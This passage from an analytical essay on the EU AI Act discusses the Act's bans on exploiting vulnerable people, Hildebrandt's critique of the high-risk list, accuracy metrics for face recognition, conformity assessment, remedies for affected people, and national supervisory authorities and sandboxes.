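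Galli and Novelli cite Luo, Tong and Fang (2019), who found that chatbots sold as well as proficient human workers when customers did not know they were dealing with a machine. Disclosing this at the start cut purchases by more than 79.7%. The results suggest that a human-like machine can influence ordinary adults, but also that disclosure, which the Act already requires, makes a large difference. Galli and Novelli, however, doubt that informing users is enough.

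They propose treating an interaction with AI as a "specific social situation" so that their idea fits the existing ban. Sociologists use the term "social situation" for almost any encounter in which people have roles, goals and expectations, and a conversation with a chatbot has all three. On this reading, the ban could protect the solvent gambler if the betting app's design made her dependent on it. But the second condition would then exclude almost nobody, and lawmakers would have had no reason to list age and disability or to write "specific".

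The Transformative Private Law post makes this objection to the concept in general. If everyone is vulnerable in some way, the word no longer identifies who needs extra protection, and policymakers can overlook real differences between groups. The post still defends the idea as a criticism of consumer law, which has long focused on poor information and weak bargaining power. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (2026), a think tank with corporate members, raises a practical problem. People's health and finances change, so a company that wanted to avoid exploiting them might have to collect more sensitive data about them. This is a fair concern for a newspaper site that sells advertising space, but less so for the betting company, which already analyses its customers' habits to time its offers.

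In *Vulnerability. Some Remarks on the Role of Vulnerability in the AI Act*, Dadà separates the question of whether vulnerability is universal or belongs to particular people from the question of whether to sort people into categories or look at their situations. Malgieri can accept that vulnerability is universal and still distinguish between people, because their situations expose them to different degrees of harm. This approach works well for assessing risks, where a provider can take more precautions as the danger grows, but it is harder to use in a ban, which needs a cut-off point.

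Bello y Villarino describes one way to handle this, a 1908 Spanish usury law under which courts annul grossly unfair loans that someone accepted out of distress, inexperience or limited mental capacity. The court looks at the borrower's actual situation, and if it annuls the loan, the lender loses the interest. The state fines a lender only after courts have annulled three of its contracts, so lenders have some warning.

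In his 2024 post, Malgieri called for authoritative interpretations of the Act's broad terms. In *Vulnerability in the EU AI Act* (Rebrean and Malgieri, 2025), he and Maria-Lucia Rebrean, a doctoral researcher at Leiden who took her first degree at VUB, set out to interpret the term "vulnerability". Their 2026 conference paper with five other researchers, listed on Rebrean's Leiden University page, examines reliance on social media as a mechanism of digital vulnerability. Malgieri had found that the ban leaves out heavy social media users, among others.

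### A feminist reading

In *Gender in a stereo-(gender)typical EU AI law* (2025), Anastasia Karagianni, a doctoral researcher at LSTS, finds only three explicit references to gender equality in the Act, two in the recitals and one in the article on voluntary codes of conduct. The EU's data protection bodies had recommended a ban on biometric systems that sort people by gender. The final Act bans biometric sorting by race, religious belief and sexual orientation, among other things, but not by gender.

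Karagianni also gives a reason to be careful with the label "vulnerable". Colonial portrayals of Indigenous women as naked and helpless served to deny them dignity and autonomy. If lawmakers simply added women to the list in Article 5(1)(b), they could reinforce a similar stereotype. This concern fits Malgieri's preference for describing situations over labelling groups.

Her other main concept is intersectionality, the study of how forms of disadvantage combine. A poor migrant woman may be easy to exploit for reasons that neither poverty nor migration explains alone. The Commission partly allows for this by accepting that several vulnerabilities can combine to worsen the harm. But the people affected must still belong to one of the listed categories, which do not include gender.

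Karagianni defines vulnerability under the Act as the potential risks and harms that people face from AI. This is too loose to settle whom the ban should protect, because it makes a vulnerable person difficult to distinguish from anyone else at risk. Her practical proposals, such as bias audits that consider gender together with race and class, do not depend on this definition.

She also wanted the Act to address sexual deepfakes, and the Digital Omnibus has since done so. The new ban is defined by the harmful output and covers any victim, so no one has to show that the victim was vulnerable. Lawmakers could do the same for gambling by banning offers that an AI system times to signs of compulsive betting. This would protect the customer in the example before she was in debt.

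## Do the risk categories and the enforcement system protect people?

The bans don't cover most AI systems, so the people affected by those systems depend on the list of high-risk uses and its enforcement for protection. Mireille Hildebrandt examined both in her July 2021 commentary on the draft Act.

Her first impression of the draft was "one of awe", because it built on existing rules for dangerous products and extended them to fundamental rights. She valued the duties to test whether a system does what its provider claims and to anticipate misuse. For example, the vendor of a CV tool would have to show that the tool ranks candidates sensibly, and consider what happens if a manager uses it to choose whom to dismiss. Her objections were about which systems the draft covered, who would check them and what affected people could do.

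### Bans that depend on harm

Three of the draft's four bans (on manipulation, exploitation of vulnerable people and social scoring by governments) applied only if an individual was harmed or treated unfavourably. Hildebrandt objected that some damage has no identifiable victim. If a campaign uses AI to send discouraging messages to its opponent's likely voters and turnout falls by 1%, no voter can show a personal loss, but the election is less fair. She added that victims can rarely prove individual harm in court even when it is probable. Strict liability could help them, but private claims cannot repair damage to democracy.

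She somewhat overstated the problem of proof, because the bans on manipulation and exploitation also covered practices *likely* to cause harm. The final Act also covers harm to groups and is no longer limited to physical or psychological harm, but it requires the harm to be "significant". Systems intended to influence elections are high-risk, so companies may sell those that meet the requirements.

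Several later bans avoid the problem. According to the online guide *EU AI Act prohibited practices*, the ban on emotion recognition depends on whether it is used in a workplace or school, and the ban on face scraping depends on what the software does. Hildebrandt had asked for some of these changes, but nothing shows that her commentary caused any of them. The EU's data protection bodies, whose June 2021 opinion she cited, had also asked for some, and *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) also stresses the role of campaign groups such as EDRi and Access Now.

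### Gaps in the high-risk list

Hildebrandt called the choice of systems in the draft's Annex III arbitrary. One entry named a technology, biometric identification, while the others named settings such as schools and courts. She also found harmful uses that no entry covered. An energy company, for example, can use consumption data to infer a customer's religion or to predict missed payments, but the entry on energy covered only the safety of the supply.

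| Subject | What she asked for | The Act now | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Social scoring by private bodies | Ban | The ban covers private and public bodies | Met |
| Live face recognition by private bodies in public places | Ban with strict exceptions | High-risk; the ban covers only law enforcement | Refused |
| Police use of live face recognition to find suspects | A stricter threshold than offences with a three-year maximum sentence | Listed offences with a maximum of at least four years | Partly met |
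| Emotion recognition | Ban with narrow exceptions, or at least high-risk status | Ban at work and in education, with medical and safety exceptions; high-risk elsewhere | Partly met |
| "Neuro-influencing" | Ban except for health purposes | No separate ban | Refused |
| Insurance | High-risk, including property insurance | High-risk for life and health insurance | Partly met |
| Housing and energy-use data | High-risk | No entry of their own | Refused |
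| Legal research, advice and decisions | High-risk | High-risk for courts and alternative dispute resolution | Partly met |

These gaps matter more because the Act may stop member states from regulating systems it does not list, as Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius pointed out. Hildebrandt warned that the Act might therefore legitimise all of those systems and leave people with less protection than before.

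The warning is only partly right, because a system left off the list can still be unlawful. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that a system outside the bans may still break other laws, such as the GDPR. A landlord whose software rejects tenants because of their ethnicity, for example, breaks discrimination law. But the Act does not require the software's maker to test it for bias, document it or keep logs, and without those records a rejected tenant will find it harder to prove discrimination.

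The final Act also created a gap that was not in the draft by exempting Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, such as a searchable CV database. A provider that relies on this exemption must still register the system in the EU database, but the Digital Omnibus removed the summary of the provider's reasons from the entry. Only authorities can ask for the full assessment.

### Accuracy, precision and recall

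Hildebrandt welcomed the draft's accuracy requirement but wanted providers to report precision, the share of a system's alarms that are correct, and recall, the share of the people it is looking for that it finds, as well.

Suppose a face-recognition system scans 100,000 people at a railway station, 10 of whom are wanted by the police. The system is right 99% of the time, whether or not the person is wanted.

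| | Wanted | Not wanted | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 9.9 | 999.9 | 1,009.8 |
| Not flagged | 0.1 | 98,990.1 | 98,990.2 |
| Total | 10 | 99,990 | 100,000 |

The system flags about 10 people correctly and about 1,000 wrongly. Its recall is 99%, but its precision is about 1% (9.9 / 1,009.8) because almost everyone at the station is innocent. For half the alarms to be correct, the system would have to be right about 99.99% of the time for people who are not wanted. A useless system can even score higher on accuracy, since a broken one that never flags anybody would be 99.99% accurate here.

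As in the draft, Article 15 does not require providers to report precision or recall. They must declare the "relevant accuracy metrics", which leaves the choice of metrics largely to them and to the technical standards. Article 14 requires two competent people to separately confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it. At the station, they would have to check about 1,010 alarms to find 10 people. EU or national law can waive the double check for police and border control where it would be disproportionate.

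Her comments on human oversight fared better. The draft required the people supervising a system to "fully understand" its capacities and limitations. She considered this impossible, since even the developers of a deep-learning system may not fully understand them. She suggested "relevant understanding", and the Act now says "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations". She had also found it excessive to require that training data be error-free and complete, and lawmakers added "to the best extent possible".

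Lawmakers kept a rule that Hildebrandt called outrageous. If a provider trains and tests a system on data from the setting where customers will use it, the law presumes that the data suit that setting. She objected that the world keeps changing. A hiring tool trained on a company's applicants from before the pandemic could benefit from this presumption even if the jobs and the applicants have since changed.

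### Who checks a system before sale?

Hildebrandt wanted independent bodies with expertise in fundamental rights to assess every Annex III system. She argued that providers left to themselves "may simply have no clue and certainly no incentive" to address risks to those rights. "Certainly no incentive" is too strong, since a provider that breaks the rules risks a large fine. But a fine deters only if an authority is likely to discover the breach, and a provider that misjudges its own system may not know it is breaking the rules.

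She accepted that qualified assessors did not yet exist and suggested making them compulsory three years after the law entered into force. It entered into force in August 2024, so her deadline would have fallen in August 2027, four months before the postponed duties for Annex III systems begin.

Lawmakers refused this demand for every area except biometrics. Even there, under *Article 43*, a provider needs outside assessment only if it does not fully apply the official technical standards. Because those standards are late, biometric providers need outside assessment until the standards appear, and can then avoid it by following them.

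The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven Annex III areas, but it has no deadline for doing so. It must first consider how well self-assessment works and whether the assessors have enough capacity. The Digital Omnibus lists the types of AI system for which member states can designate assessors. The only Annex III systems on the list are biometric, so the EU is not yet preparing assessors for hiring or credit tools.

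Outside assessment would not solve everything either. Providers can choose their assessor and normally pay it, which gives the assessor a reason not to be too strict.

In *Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gianclaudio Malgieri and the American law professor Frank Pasquale go further and propose treating high-risk systems as unlawful by default, unless developers justify them in advance. A developer would have to show, among other things, that its system is accurate and does not discriminate or manipulate. The Act, by contrast, allows the vendor of a CV tool to start selling it without anyone's permission.

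The main objection to prior approval is that it is costly and keeps useful products off the market. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* mentions persistent concerns that EU digital rules already delay products. Under a licence system, hospitals might wait months for a tool that detects strokes earlier, and the wait would be harder for a small developer to survive than for a large one. Software also changes often, and the Act already requires a new assessment after each substantial modification. If a public authority had to carry out that assessment, important corrections could be delayed too.

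This is a good argument against licensing all high-risk systems at once, particularly since the authorities are already late setting up the simpler system. It is weaker against Hildebrandt's plan, which allowed time to train assessors, and against licensing only a few uses where mistakes are especially hard to reverse, such as police face recognition.

In September 2023 other academics published an appeal, hosted by the Brussels Privacy Hub, for the final law to require a fundamental rights impact assessment from organisations that use AI. Parliament had proposed one that June for nearly all deployers of high-risk systems. The negotiators kept it mainly for public bodies and providers of public services, but also for companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Deployers must send the results to the market surveillance authority, but do not need its approval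 before they start using the system. Under the Digital Omnibus the AI Office will provide a questionnaire, which will make the assessment cheaper but could encourage deployers to treat it as just a form to fill in.

### What can an affected person do?

The draft gave individuals no new rights. Hildebrandt proposed four:

- a right not to be subject to prohibited practices;
- a right to object to decisions made by high-risk systems;
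- a right to seek a court injunction, or to have an NGO seek one on one's behalf;
- a right for specialised NGOs to seek injunctions in their own name.

The Act grants none of these in full. Lawmakers explained in Recital 170 that EU and national law "already provide effective remedies". A rejected job applicant can sue for discrimination, but may not know how the AI tool ranked the candidates.

Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. But the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85* page shows that the authority only has to take the complaint "into account" in its work. Under the GDPR, which is stricter, a data protection authority must keep the complainant informed, and the complainant can go to court if the authority does nothing for three months.

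Applicants can also have difficulty finding the right authority, because they may have no way of knowing whether the vendor of a CV tool also made the underlying model, and so whether the AI Office supervises the tool. According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, the Office's general complaints tool does not accept anonymous complaints. A separate channel does, but only from people with a professional connection to the provider.

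Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. According to the Commission's *Article 86* page, this right excludes critical infrastructure and applies only where no other EU law already provides it. Article 86 also gives no right to a new decision, so it does not meet Hildebrandt's demand for a right to object. The GDPR's protections against solely automated decisions include a right to contest them, but a job applicant loses these protections if a recruiter genuinely reviews the automated ranking.

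Her proposals for NGOs came closest to success. Article 110, which has applied since 27 July 2026, adds the AI Act to the EU directive on collective consumer actions. Approved organisations can now ask a court to stop a company's breach without proving that any consumer suffered a loss. This partly addresses her point about proof, although the ban on manipulation still depends on harm. The directive protects consumers, so it does not help people denied benefits by a public authority, and it probably does not help job applicants.

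Hildebrandt expected a separate law on liability for AI to follow in early 2022. The Commission proposed one that September and announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. A new product liability directive applies to software sold after 9 December 2026, but mainly covers injury, property damage and loss of data. A candidate rejected for a job because of a biased ranking would have to rely on discrimination or data protection law.

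### Who supervises?

Rocco Saverino, a researcher at LSTS, compares data protection authorities with market surveillance authorities in *What's the Difference Between DPAs and MSAs?* According to LSTS, the article examines their powers and independence, and the overlap between the two laws.

The independence of the authorities matters to the people affected. EU treaty law guarantees it for data protection authorities. The AI Act also requires market surveillance authorities to act independently, but they may be part of a ministry. In *Need for independent national market surveillance authorities under the AI Act* (2024), 34 groups, including the European consumer organisation BEUC, complained that some of the first market surveillance authorities were under political control.

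The Act settles which authority is responsible only for most AI systems used in policing, migration and justice, which it assigns to data protection authorities or equivalent bodies. *Responsible authorities for the enforcement of the AI Act on national level* (2024) reports that the European Data Protection Board recommended data protection authorities for these uses and asked states to consider them for others. The European Data Protection Supervisor (2026), which supervises AI in the EU's own institutions, told a parliamentary working group that many early commentators had expected states to copy this arrangement. States chose differently, mainly because "the market" covers so much.

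States were also slow to choose their authorities. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that 13 had not announced theirs one week before the August 2025 deadline. In *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, the law firm CMS also counts 208 bodies that protect fundamental rights, and warns that each could interpret the Act differently. Sector regulators know their industries, but a person with a complaint may have to deal with several of them. A rejected job applicant might also need to go to an equality body, which can still use any powers it has under other laws to request documents directly from the company.

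Authorities will also advise companies before a product reaches the market. Each member state must set up at least one regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which a provider develops and tests a system under supervision. Nathan Genicot, an affiliated researcher at LSTS, wrote a report on sandboxes that, according to LSTS, covers the legal framework and existing practice in Europe.

Sandboxes mostly offer advice. Participants who follow the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith are also safe from fines, but this protection matters little under the AI Act itself, because most of the Act's duties start only when a product is sold or put into use. Article 57 extends the protection to other laws if the authorities responsible for them helped supervise the test. It could matter more under the GDPR, which applies as soon as a developer uses personal data. But it is doubtful that the AI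 Act can restrict data protection authorities in this way, since other provisions of the Act leave their powers intact.

Two relaxations are more substantial. In a sandbox, developers of some public-interest systems, for example in healthcare, may reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose. Providers can also test high-risk systems on real people before completing a conformity assessment, inside or outside a sandbox. Tests outside a sandbox can last up to six months and be extended once for another six. The people tested must normally give informed consent, and providers remain liable for any damage the tests cause.

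Supporters cite a British sandbox for financial technology, whose participants raised more capital than comparable firms. This suggests that sandboxes reassure investors, but not that they make products safer. In the EU, only one of the 27 member states had a working sandbox in May 2026, according to The Regulatory Review. The Digital Omnibus has moved the deadline for the others from August 2026 to 2 August 2027.
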